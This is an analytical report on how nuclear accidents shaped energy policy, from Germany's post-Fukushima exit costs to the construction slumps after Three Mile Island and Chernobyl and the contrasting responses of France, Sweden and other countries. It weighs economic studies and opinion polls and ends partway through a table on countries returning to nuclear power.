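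The working paper also estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It valued these deaths at $8.7 billion, out of a total cost of $12.2 billion. This calculation used the emissions that power stations reported. A second, based on pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The number of deaths is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two. The total cost also depends on how much we think it is worth spending to prevent a death. Jarvis and colleagues used $7.9 million. At $3 million, the lowest value they considered, the total falls to $6.4 billion.

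In return, Germans gained a lower risk of a nuclear accident and had less waste to store. The working paper valued these benefits together at only $0.2 billion a year. It also assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run until 2032, which made the total cost of closing them about $250 billion, and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the top of a Japanese estimate. On those assumptions, the closures would break even only if Germany had faced a one in three chance of such an accident over the 21 years to 2032.

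With the lower costs in the published paper, the break-even chance falls to roughly 10 to 25 per cent, which still looks far higher than Germany's actual risk. An estimate cited in the working paper gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident on this scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so if they were about as safe as average, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most 1 per cent.

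Some members of the Ethics Commission would say that this kind of multiplication makes no sense for nuclear disasters. They could fairly add that an accident near a large German city might cost more than Fukushima. But people who live near coal plants did not agree to breathe the smoke, either. The commission had also recommended closing the reactors only if something less risky replaced them. If coal replaced more than half of the lost electricity, Germany did not meet that condition in the years after 2011.

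In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans still supported the exit. Deaths from air pollution are very hard to trace to a particular power station, whereas everyone knew which reactors had failed at Fukushima. The electricity companies sued for compensation. Their reactors lost about $1.6 billion a year in operating profits, but Germany's coal and lignite plants, many of which the same four companies owned, earned about $0.7 billion more.

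### How defenders of the exit reply

Defenders of the exit say that renewable energy replaced the reactors. Renewable sources produced about 270 TWh in the first year after the last closures, as reported in *Status Quo* (2024) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. The institute's Bruno Burger put the increase over the previous year at 33 TWh, more than the last three reactors had been producing. Over the same period, electricity from fossil fuels fell from 210 to about 160 TWh, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s nuclear exit* (2024).

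These figures disprove the claim that Germany burned more coal after April 2023 than before. They do not show that closing the reactors was harmless, because wind and solar plants could have run alongside the reactors, and fossil fuel use would then probably have fallen further. The comparison also starts in a year when Germany was running extra coal plants during the energy crisis, which makes the later figures look better. WePlanet, a pro-nuclear campaign group, similarly argues that, since 2011, Germany could have used its new renewable energy to replace coal instead of nuclear power.

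A better objection to the cost estimate is that the exit itself led Germany to build more renewable energy. After the 2011 decision, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues tested this objection by assuming that without the exit, Germany would have had 30 TWh less renewable electricity a year by 2017. This lowered their estimate of the cost of the closures from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year, which was not enough to change their conclusion. The effect could be larger over several decades if early German demand helped make solar panels cheaper for everyone.

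Cost is another common argument for the closures. *Plans for Expanding Nuclear Power Plants Lack Technological and Economic Foundations* (Wimmers, Böse and colleagues, 2023) points out that nuclear power has been one of the most expensive sources of energy since the 1950s. This is a good reason not to build new reactors, but most of the cost of the German ones had been paid long before. Keeping them open would have required investment, which one estimate in the working paper puts at about €500 million per reactor, or €8.5 billion for all 17. This one-time payment is roughly equal to one to three years of the estimated annual cost of closing them.

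The age of the reactors is a more serious objection. Kersten and colleagues argue that old reactors are more prone to faults and that the technical case for limiting their operating lives was strong before Fukushima. In 2011 the Reactor Safety Commission found no clear link between age and robustness, but it did not assess how the plants would perform in the 2030s.

The cost estimate also measures the effect of closing the reactors, which is not quite the same as the effect of Fukushima. Jarvis and colleagues compare the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running, much as they would have under the 2010 law. Under the 2002 law, most of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway, and coal plants would probably have replaced much of their output then too. Fukushima was therefore responsible for most of the €3 billion to €8 billion a year if the 2010 extension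 would otherwise have lasted, but most of that cost came from the 2002 decision if a later government would have reversed the extension.

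## How much did reactor building fall worldwide after each accident?

Italy and Germany reacted more strongly to the accidents than most countries, so their histories are a poor guide to the effect on reactor building worldwide. Economists have tried to measure that effect by comparing all the countries that have nuclear plants. The slump in construction starts began in 1977, nine years before Chernobyl, and builders started far fewer reactors after that accident. The studies disagree about how much the accidents added to the slump.

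### Construction starts

Construction starts respond to an accident much sooner than grid connections do. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) uses annual figures on starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Its model predicts how much reactor capacity a country would begin building each year from how much it began the year before, its energy use and how much it usually built. The paper attributes any shortfall from this prediction after an accident to the accident. It tests for the effects of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland.

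An accident might affect one country for two years and another for twenty, so for each country Csereklyei tried every combination of durations for the three accidents, 30,504 in all, and kept the one that fitted best. Her estimate of the average effect across countries was almost exactly zero for Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl it was −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, and very unlikely to be due to chance.

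She takes this to mean that without Chernobyl, countries would have started 82 per cent more capacity a year, but the figure is not reliable as a percentage. In at least half of the observations a country started no reactors, and zero has no logarithm, so she added one megawatt to every figure. On the resulting scale, going from no reactors to one of 1,000 megawatts counts as an increase of 6.9, while a second adds only 0.7. The model therefore mostly measures whether a country started anything at all. A drop of 0.82 roughly matches a fall of 12 percentage points in a country's chance of starting a 1,000-megawatt reactor in a given year. Allowing for a steady downward trend in construction reduces the drop to 0.54, or about 8 percentage points, so a third of the apparent effect may have been a decline already under way.

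The results for individual countries fall into four groups. Two more countries had too little data.

| Estimated effect of Chernobyl on construction starts | Countries |
|---|---|
| Fall lasting until the data end in 2009 | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Iran, Mexico, South Africa |
| Fall that ended earlier | China (1995), India (1999), South Korea (2005) |
| Fall too uncertain to distinguish from chance | Argentina, Brazil, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Switzerland |
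| No fall | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia, Sweden, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |

Csereklyei concludes that an accident's effect can wear off after ten to thirty years, as it did in parts of Asia, and that it lasts longest where the accident happened, where fallout landed or where the public puts heavy pressure on governments. The table supports this only loosely, because Mexico and South Africa are a long way from Chernobyl, and she found no link between the length of the effect and the distance from a country's capital to the plant. She also notes that France was already getting about two thirds of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s, so it may have stopped building because it had enough.

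More basically, the country results are unreliable because the study chose the years that fit best and then tested those same years, which often makes chance patterns look significant. The model also links the Lucens accident to less reactor building in China until 2004, a link Csereklyei herself considers unlikely. The results for Russia and Ukraine are also unreliable, because their energy figures start only in 1985.

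For the United States, she found a very large effect from Three Mile Island, lasting until 2009, and none from Chernobyl. But no American reactor started construction in those thirty years, so any lasting change that began in 1979 would fit the data almost perfectly. The model also leaves out the collapse in orders before the accident.

Interest rates and inflation made no significant difference in her tests, which seems to contradict the view that expensive borrowing hurt the industry. But she had complete figures for only two countries, the United States and South Africa.

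### Why another study blames Three Mile Island too

Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012) found that both accidents substantially reduced construction. According to Csereklyei, Fuhrmann estimated how likely a country was to build a nuclear plant, given its economic development, dependence on imported energy, access to nuclear suppliers and other factors. This difference in method probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because Csereklyei's scale for how much capacity a country starts also mostly captures whether it builds at all.

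A likelier explanation is that the studies treat the slump that began in 1977 differently. Csereklyei's model includes the previous year's starts, so it partly accounts for a slump that was already under way. A comparison of the years before and after 1979 that left this out would attribute the whole decline to the accident. She also let the effect's duration vary by country, and construction rose after 1979 in some countries, including France and South Korea, which offset the fall in the United States. Her result for Three Mile Island is easier to believe, because a worldwide effect should have been visible in countries like these.

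According to both studies, countries with reactors tend to keep building them. Fuhrmann expected these countries to continue building after Fukushima, but thought the accident had made other countries much less likely to start nuclear programmes.

### The apparent break in 1986

Chernobyl looks far more important in a study that counts operating reactors instead of construction starts. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the yearly growth in the number of reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After 1986, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before.

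The decline was concentrated in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, where growth fell by 0.7 reactors a year. Adjusting for national income or for each country's trend puts the drop at between 1.0 and 1.2. In the other 19 countries, growth did not fall without these adjustments and fell by about 0.3 with them. The democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 and had been adding them fastest, so their growth could also fall the most.

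Makarin and colleagues say the American reactor fleet grew steeply even after Three Mile Island but stopped growing after Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States and that Three Mile Island had very little effect on it.

Reactors open many years after companies order them, so a fall in openings can reflect decisions made long before. American orders ended in 1978, so if each reactor took ten years to finish, new ones would have stopped opening around 1988 even without Chernobyl. Companies also cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the American reactors that opened in 1986 had been ordered at least twelve years earlier. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* attributes the growth in American nuclear output up to 1990 to plants approved before 1977.

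The number of licensed American reactors also kept growing after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rising from 101 to 112 over the next four years. Few American reactors were still unfinished when the accident happened, so it could not have stopped many.

The world total followed a similar pattern. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, it rose from 363 reactors in 1985 to 420 in 1989, and then to only 443 by 2019. Growth fell from about 14 reactors a year in the late 1980s to less than one a year afterwards. Construction starts had been falling since 1977, so we would expect growth to slow around the end of the 1980s even without Chernobyl.

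*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the research, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Unlike a fall in orders, delays could immediately reduce the number of new reactors. But a delayed reactor still opens eventually unless its owner abandons it, so delays alone would not keep the total flat for thirty years.

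Chernobyl may well have caused part of the long stagnation, despite the lag. If the accident discouraged a company from starting a reactor in 1990, the gap would appear in the number of operating reactors only around 2000. But the timing of the slowdown is not evidence that Chernobyl contributed to it. Construction starts are better evidence, though flawed, and they suggest a real but uncertain effect.

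Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. They multiply the drop of 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years. The same calculation with their two adjusted estimates would give about 800 or 900 missing reactors, roughly twice as many as now operate worldwide. They also extend past trends to estimate that the United States alone lost 173 reactors, or four to five a year. American companies had ordered none in the seven years before the accident, so this estimate holds only if the boom of the early 1970s would otherwise have returned.

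### Did fossil-fuel companies exploit the accident?

Makarin and colleagues think that the coal, oil and gas industries used the fear of another Chernobyl to turn politicians against a competitor. They matched campaign donations with about 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members became more hostile to nuclear power when they received more money from fossil-fuel companies, but only after Chernobyl and mainly on bills where the vote was close.

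Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other firms, by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle and 49 per cent over the following decade. The difference disappeared in the 2000s, then reached 145 per cent after Fukushima. The increases after Chernobyl are only weakly significant, and they seem to come mostly from more companies donating, since those that donated did not clearly give more. Oil prices had also collapsed shortly before Chernobyl, so oil companies had other reasons to seek support in Congress.

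Newspapers that depended on fossil-fuel advertising also became more critical of nuclear power after Chernobyl. The researchers collected articles from the three largest daily papers in each state for the six months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to classify them by their attitude to nuclear energy. Papers with twice the share of fossil-fuel advertising published roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles afterwards. Fossil-fuel companies had not bought extra advertisements, so editors may have been trying not to offend existing advertisers. Or these papers may have served coal and oil regions, where readers had their own reasons to dislike nuclear power.

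The British evidence is more convincing. Coal miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and the unions had just lost a long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on miners. After Chernobyl, the average number of anti-nuclear speeches per member rose by about 1.5 a year more among the members these unions sponsored than among other members. The average for all members was about one such speech every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and those sponsored by the miners' unions did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation. The increase began around the 1987 general election, not in the first months after the accident.

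All this is fairly good evidence that fossil-fuel interests tried to exploit Chernobyl, but much weaker evidence that they stopped any reactors. Congress had no new American orders to block, and the British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power. The lobbying could have made it harder for the American industry to recover, but it came far too late to have caused the collapse.

### Older reactors and dirtier air

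With few new reactors opening, operators kept old ones running longer. Makarin and colleagues found that the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to those elsewhere. They used records of past incidents to estimate how risk varies with a reactor's age and design, and found that the predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the average level.

However, actual accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who also compiled the incident records. Better equipment and training seem to have more than made up for the reactors' age. The study found no comparable improvement in the risk of extremely costly accidents, which are too rare for anyone to estimate how they depend on reactor age.

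Makarin and colleagues also estimate how many years of life people lost because power stations burned fossil fuels instead. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2020, they found that outside China, air pollution in the nearest city fell by about a fifth when a nuclear plant opened. In China it fell by more. From the drop outside China, they estimated that each plant saves 816,058 years of life among people nearby. Multiplying this by 389 missing plants gives about 318 million years of life lost worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

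They say these totals should not be taken literally, because the pollution data begin long after Chernobyl and a plant might replace more or less fossil fuel now than it did then. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller fleet may have avoided. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Makarin, in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, promises a major revision. A later summary, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), raises the total to 380 million.

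The total is probably much too high. Besides relying on a doubtful number of missing reactors, the calculation applies the 816,058 years of life saved by a whole plant, which often has several reactors, to each of the 389 individual reactors. American sites had an average of 1.6 reactors each in 2011. At that ratio, the 318 million would fall to about 200 million. The calculation also counts as many years of life saved for a reactor that would have opened in 2020 as for one that would have opened in 1987.

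Germany's closures provide a rough check on the benefit of each reactor. The higher of Jarvis and colleagues' two estimates is 1,100 deaths a year, or around 160 for each large reactor's worth of lost electricity. If a reactor runs for 40 years and each death shortens a life by ten years, one reactor saves about 64,000 years of life, less than a tenth of the figure that Makarin and colleagues use. A reactor would save more where coal plants are dirtier or more people live nearby, but German conditions should be reasonably typical of the rich democracies where Makarin and colleagues think most of the missing reactors would have been built.

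Even with this lower figure, Chernobyl probably did more harm through air pollution than through radiation. If the accident eventually causes 16,000 cancer deaths, and each victim loses 20 years of life, the total is 320,000 years. Using fossil fuels in place of five unbuilt reactors would cause about the same loss, and Italy alone gave up three large reactors. Marginal Revolution reaches the same conclusion, but says the pollution index behind the estimate of 318 million may be too high.

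### Construction since Fukushima

Construction starts recovered in the late 2000s, just before Fukushima. Work began on more than 11 reactors in both 2009 and 2010, the only years in the past 40 to exceed the 2025 total of 11, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The timing suggests that Fukushima ended this small boom, but two years are weak evidence of a trend, and it is hard to say how long the boom would have lasted without the accident.

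The total number of reactors under construction has hardly changed since the year after the accident, when Blandford and May counted more than sixty. There were 66 at the start of 2026, more than half of them in China, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026).

| | World | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts, 2020–2025 | 51 | 35 | 69% |
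| Construction starts, 2025 | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Under construction, 1 January 2026 | 66 | 36 | 55% |

Other counts differ slightly. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* lists ten construction starts in 2025 and reactors under construction in 15 countries. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report* lists 11 countries, partly because it leaves out projects whose builders have suspended work, including two reactors in Japan. In all the counts, China started building nine reactors in 2025 and has about half of the world's reactor construction.

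Outside China, the world's reactor fleet is shrinking. From 2005 to 2024, operators retired 106 reactors worldwide and opened 102, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*. *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an Ecologist article critical of nuclear power, calculates that China gained some 50 reactors over about 20 years while the rest of the world lost about as many. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, but their share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent because total electricity production grew faster.

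The delay between starting and finishing a reactor still makes recent figures easy to misread. Only three or four reactors joined the grid in 2025, depending on the source, which looks like a slump if we ignore the 11 on which construction began that year. One of the new reactors, in China, had taken just over five years to build, and another, in India, more than 13. Most of the reactors China started building in 2025 will probably open in the early 2030s, when few other countries will have new ones to open. From 2020 to 2025, Chinese and Russian companies started building every new reactor in the world except one in South Korea.

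## Why did some countries change course while others carried on?

Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led Sweden to hold a referendum on nuclear power. France went on building reactors even after Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe. To explain these differences, we need to know why some accidents frighten people much more than others, and why governments with similarly worried voters responded very differently.

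### Why fear does not follow the death toll

Nuclear power is among the least risky ways to produce electricity if risk is measured as the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Most people judge risks differently. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic traced much of the difference to dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard if they feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many people at once or if it threatens future generations. A hazard seems unfamiliar if it is new or invisible, or if the harm appears only years later. People rated nuclear power high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and considered it far more dangerous than experts did. Csereklyei notes that Slovic linked their anxiety to unfavourable news coverage and to the association between reactors and nuclear weapons.

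The effect of an accident also depends on what people think it reveals about future risk. Passengers learn little new about trains from a crash that kills 50 people. A reactor accident that kills nobody can cause much more alarm if people take it as a sign that engineers do not understand reactors as well as they claimed. Three Mile Island was a signal accident, meaning one whose effect comes mainly from what people think it reveals.

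Such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose people had known both estimates of how often serious core damage occurs: the government's, once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the insurers', once in 400. If American reactors had run for a total of 500 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be 2.5 per cent on the government's figure and 71 per cent on the insurers'. Someone who had given the insurers' figure a one in ten chance of being right should have raised that to about three in four after the accident. But Three Mile Island was also reassuring, because the containment held and almost no radiation got out. People could therefore find support in it for whatever they already believed about nuclear power.

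### How Three Mile Island changed opinion

Before the accident, American supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in Harris polls. The lead fell to one point soon afterwards and recovered to 19 by August, but opponents were ahead in two polls in October and November, around the time the Kemeny commission published its report. By January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points. These figures come from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls. The second drop fits Slovic's account well, because the Kemeny report revealed how badly the industry and its regulator had performed, but no new harm.

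Americans had good reason to distrust what they heard during the accident. A spokesman for Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown. The NRC soon said that a meltdown was possible, and part of the core had already melted. In several polls, a majority accused the company of concealing the danger.

The accident also resembled *The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company that covers up a near-meltdown, which had opened less than two weeks earlier. Time magazine remarked that the plant spokesman's statements could have come from the script, and Newsweek illustrated its coverage with pictures from the film. In the first week, television networks gave 40 per cent of their evening news to the accident. The film probably made a meltdown easier to imagine and the company harder to believe, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the news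 coverage.

One poll result fits the idea of a signal accident less well. In the week after the accident, 30 per cent of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. The share who called them very safe or somewhat safe also rose, from 64 to 67 per cent. If people had taken the accident as a warning of worse to come, we would expect them to have rated the plants as much more dangerous. Yet in three other polls, between 50 and 75 per cent rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. Perhaps many people had already assumed that accidents could happen, and instead lost trust in the companies that wanted to build more plants. Pollsters could also shift the opposition they recorded by 40 points by changing how much assurance about safety a question contained.

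Opposition had been growing before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978, a Harris poll found that 56 per cent of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community, a sharp reversal of earlier results, and a poll soon after the accident found almost no further change. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* links the rise in local opposition between 1976 and 1986 to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the Harris figures suggest that a good part of it came before either. In a poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42 per cent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their opinion.

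The lasting effect is harder to measure. The sociologist Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled three decades of polls, in which about 60 per cent of Americans supported new plants before Three Mile Island and the public was evenly split immediately afterwards. Rosa writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Americans remained ambivalent until Chernobyl turned a large majority against new plants, and that opponents still led by 60 to 26 per cent in March 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that support had already been falling from its early high levels before Three Mile Island, though it was still well above 50 per cent. The two accidents therefore cannot explain all of the long decline.

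Nearly everyone in other countries with reactors heard about Three Mile Island, but its effect on public opinion varied. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. Opposition may even have fallen in France, although 76 per cent of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic and only 13 per cent thought their own country was immune.

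### Why France kept building

French support for nuclear power fell from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978. In June 1977 a protest against a new type of reactor at Creys-Malville turned violent, leaving one person dead and 100 injured. The national programme continued regardless, and France has only ever cancelled two reactors.

Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, attribute the difference to each government's ability to keep its promises to the nuclear industry. An electricity company spends heavily on a reactor that it cannot move or easily sell, and earns nothing from it until the plant opens. It therefore has to trust the government not to change the rules after construction begins.

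Their model places nuclear policies on a line from friendly to hostile. The US Congress tolerates any policy within a certain range, because passing a law to correct it takes effort. A court that is less friendly to nuclear power than the regulator can move policy to the hostile end of that range, but Congress will overrule it if it goes further. During the 1970s, the range shifted towards the hostile end as Congress became less favourable to nuclear power, and widened as Congress became more divided. This gave the courts more room to act and opponents a reason to sue. In France, the president and his ministers set nuclear policy, party discipline kept parliament in line, and judges had almost no power to interfere. French opponents could hold large protests, but they had few ways to stop a particular reactor.

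| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Formal points at which the public could take part in licensing | At least six | One, early in the process |
| Average delay in construction, 1974–84 | About 39 months | 5.5 months |
| Time from order to operation, 1954 | Just over 3 years | 2 years |
| Time from order to operation, 1979 | Almost 13 years | 6 years |
| Interest during construction, per kilowatt | $296 | $171 |

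The single French hearing often took place before the state electricity company, EDF, had applied for a licence. EDF could look into several sites and choose the one where it met the least resistance. Courts suspended construction permits only twice, at Flamanville and Belleville-sur-Loire, and the highest administrative court lifted both suspensions within six months.

American opponents of nuclear power sued the NRC much more often in 1982 than in 1975. Delmas and Heiman count 15 cases in 1975, 50 in 1978, 57 in 1979, 59 in 1980 and 83 in 1982. The number did not jump around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident gave opponents new arguments, but they had already learned how to use the courts.

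This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the courts, because the two countries differed in many other ways. France had one electricity company, one reactor builder, little fuel of its own and, from 1975, a single type of reactor. It also helped that EDF had committed itself to a large fleet before the accident, launching 18 reactors in the two years after the government sped up the programme in March 1974. American companies had also ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but they no longer had enough customers for the electricity.

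France had also not fully bound itself to nuclear power, because its political system protected the programme from opponents only as long as the people in charge wanted to keep it. Earlier theorists argued that divided powers and independent courts make a government's promises more believable, because no single politician can break them. Delmas and Heiman accept that this was true of the United States until opponents organised. But a government that nobody can obstruct can also change course quickly, as France did in 1969 when President Georges Pompidou abandoned French-developed gas-cooled reactors for American technology. A later president could have dropped nuclear power with as little resistance.

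Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, ran a broader test, comparing construction costs and times across 1,340 observations of power plants worldwide. The people who live near a plant bear most of the risk, while the benefits spread across the country. A local government with real powers gives these neighbours a way to fight the project, so unpopular plants should cost more where government is decentralised. Benson found that decentralisation raised the cost of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants in democracies but made no difference to the cost of oil and gas plants, which tend to provoke less opposition. Within the United States, state politics were correlated with the cost of nuclear plants but not of coal plants.

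These results are good evidence that decentralisation matters, because if a country were expensive to build in generally, its gas plants should be expensive too. However, Benson did not measure local opposition directly, so its role is an inference. South Korea provides a small example of how local opposition might affect construction. After political reforms gave local authorities more power, a county cancelled the construction permits for new reactors at Yonggwang and delayed the work.

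### Why Chernobyl brought Germans onto the streets but not the French

Opponents also need politicians who will take up their cause. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) counts protests against nuclear power in four countries from 1975 to 1989, using reports from one national newspaper in each. After Chernobyl, protests surged in West Germany, and Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France the number of protests rose slightly but attendance did not, and in the Netherlands there was no change in protest.

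Official responses differed just as much. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, the authorities told children not to play on the grass and lettuces were left unharvested, while the French authorities on the other side declared very similar lettuces harmless. The French government suggested that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party contradicted it. The West German government was equally reassuring, but state and local authorities ignored its reassurances and closed playgrounds and swimming pools.

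Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the contrast to each country's politics when news of Chernobyl arrived. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. They had an organisation, a target and the support of the Social Democrats. French campaigners had lost their main ally in 1981, when the Socialists won power and continued the programme they had promised to change. The Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new reactors, but an election was close, so it quickly postponed the decision and left protesters with nothing to oppose. The Swiss government did much the same in October 1986 with a planned plant at Kaiseraugst.

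Radiation is a simpler explanation for the protests and may have contributed to them, but it cannot explain where they happened. Among the four countries, protest was greater where more fallout landed, as average radiation doses in the first year were higher in Germany and Switzerland than in France and the Netherlands. However, nobody knew these averages in the first weeks, and parts of France briefly recorded radiation at up to 400 times the normal level. There were also mass demonstrations at Brokdorf in northern Germany, which received little fallout.

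Koopmans and Duyvendak also claim, more surprisingly, that public opinion followed nuclear policy more than it led it. The table shows the percentage-point lead of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable over those who found it worthwhile. A minus sign means supporters were ahead. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
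|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

The countries with the most public opposition in 1978 did not complete the least of their plans, as they should have if governments had simply obeyed public opinion. Across the eight countries, the correlation between opposition in 1978 and the proportion of the plan completed by 1988 is about +0.3, which is weak and in the wrong direction. For opposition in 1987, the correlation is about −0.8, which is strong. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people came to accept reactors they saw no chance of stopping, and took a stalled programme as proof that something was wrong with it.

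Eight countries is a small sample, and the 1987 poll was taken after Chernobyl, so the accident may have moved opinion in Italy and Denmark more than policy did. Britain is an exception, as Koopmans and Duyvendak admit, because problems within its industry held up the programme more than its weak protest movement did. Still, the table is a reason not to treat an opinion poll taken after an accident as the cause of what the government did next.

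### Sweden's referendum

Sweden is the clearest case of an accident abroad changing official policy, though the change meant little at first. Swedish parties had argued about nuclear power since the Centre Party turned against it in the 1970s, according to *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017). The Social Democrats, then in opposition under Olof Palme, had long supported reactors and resisted calls for a referendum. On 4 April 1979, a week after Three Mile Island, Palme announced that he now wanted one. He feared losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in the September election, according to Löfstedt, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026). The other parties agreed to a referendum within hours.

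The Social Democrats' voters disagreed about nuclear power, so holding a referendum after the election was convenient for the party. Supporters and opponents could both vote Social Democrat in September and vote on nuclear power separately the following year.

In Sweden's 1980 referendum, nearly 80 per cent voted for a moratorium on new construction, according to *Nuclear Energy Policy in the European Union*. This figure exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because all three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out. Parliament then decided to close all the reactors by 2010. In the meantime, the government let operators load fuel into new reactors and finish those under construction.

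The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded, according to Csereklyei's summary, that Sweden would not have held a referendum without Three Mile Island, but that the parties acted mainly to protect their image and short-term interests. One influential theory holds that policy changes when a shock weakens the coalition in charge or, more rarely, alters its basic beliefs. Nohrstedt thinks this leaves out self-interest, and that an outside shock is more likely to change policy if someone in power sees it as a threat or an opportunity.

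Chernobyl is a useful test of this idea. It was a much worse accident, it dropped fallout on Sweden itself, and public pressure was immense, yet the government did not speed up the phase-out. If changed beliefs had driven policy, Chernobyl should have had the larger effect. But the parties had already agreed on a distant closing date, and they had less need of another way out.

### When an accident redirected a programme

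A country could change course without an accident. In 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by a margin of about 1 per cent to block a completed nuclear plant, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Where an accident did change a country's course, some of the following conditions usually held, though none fits every case.

- The programme was already in economic trouble. This fits the United States best, where orders had almost stopped before Three Mile Island. It does not fit the reactors that Germany closed in 2011, which were profitable.
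- Opponents were organised and had a strong party on their side, as in Italy, Sweden and Germany. French opponents had such an ally until 1981 and then lost it. But the support of a party in opposition was not enough, because West Germany had the largest protests after Chernobyl and its government kept its nuclear policy.
- The country had other ways to produce electricity. McKee (2014), in *Explaining Nuclear Energy Pursuance*, argues that access to other energy sources explains nuclear policy in the United States, Germany and Japan better than public opposition or closeness to a disaster. France, with little fuel of its own, also fits. Italy and Denmark do not, unless we count imported fuel as a substitute, and then almost every country had one.
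- Opponents had many chances to block a project. American courts and Italian regions delayed reactors for years before any accident. But Switzerland and Germany, which are both federal, had reached 84 and 72 per cent of their planned nuclear share by 1988, compared with 11 per cent in the more centralised Netherlands. Blocking points seem to explain delay and cost better than they explain a change of course.
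- A decision was already pending. The Dutch and Swiss governments could respond to Chernobyl simply by postponing new plants, and Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only three months before Fukushima. Plants close to completion were much safer. Sweden finished its reactors, and the United States finished dozens. Montalto in Italy is the main exception, and it took the fall of a government to stop it.

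## Have countries that turned away from nuclear power returned to it?

Japan, Belgium and Italy have at least partly reversed their policies of turning away from nuclear power, while Germany has not. By late 2026, none of those three had started building a new reactor under its new policy.

| | Turned away | Turned back | Time between | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | March 2011, accident | August 2015, first lasting restart | 4 years | Two to five replacement reactors by the 2040s |
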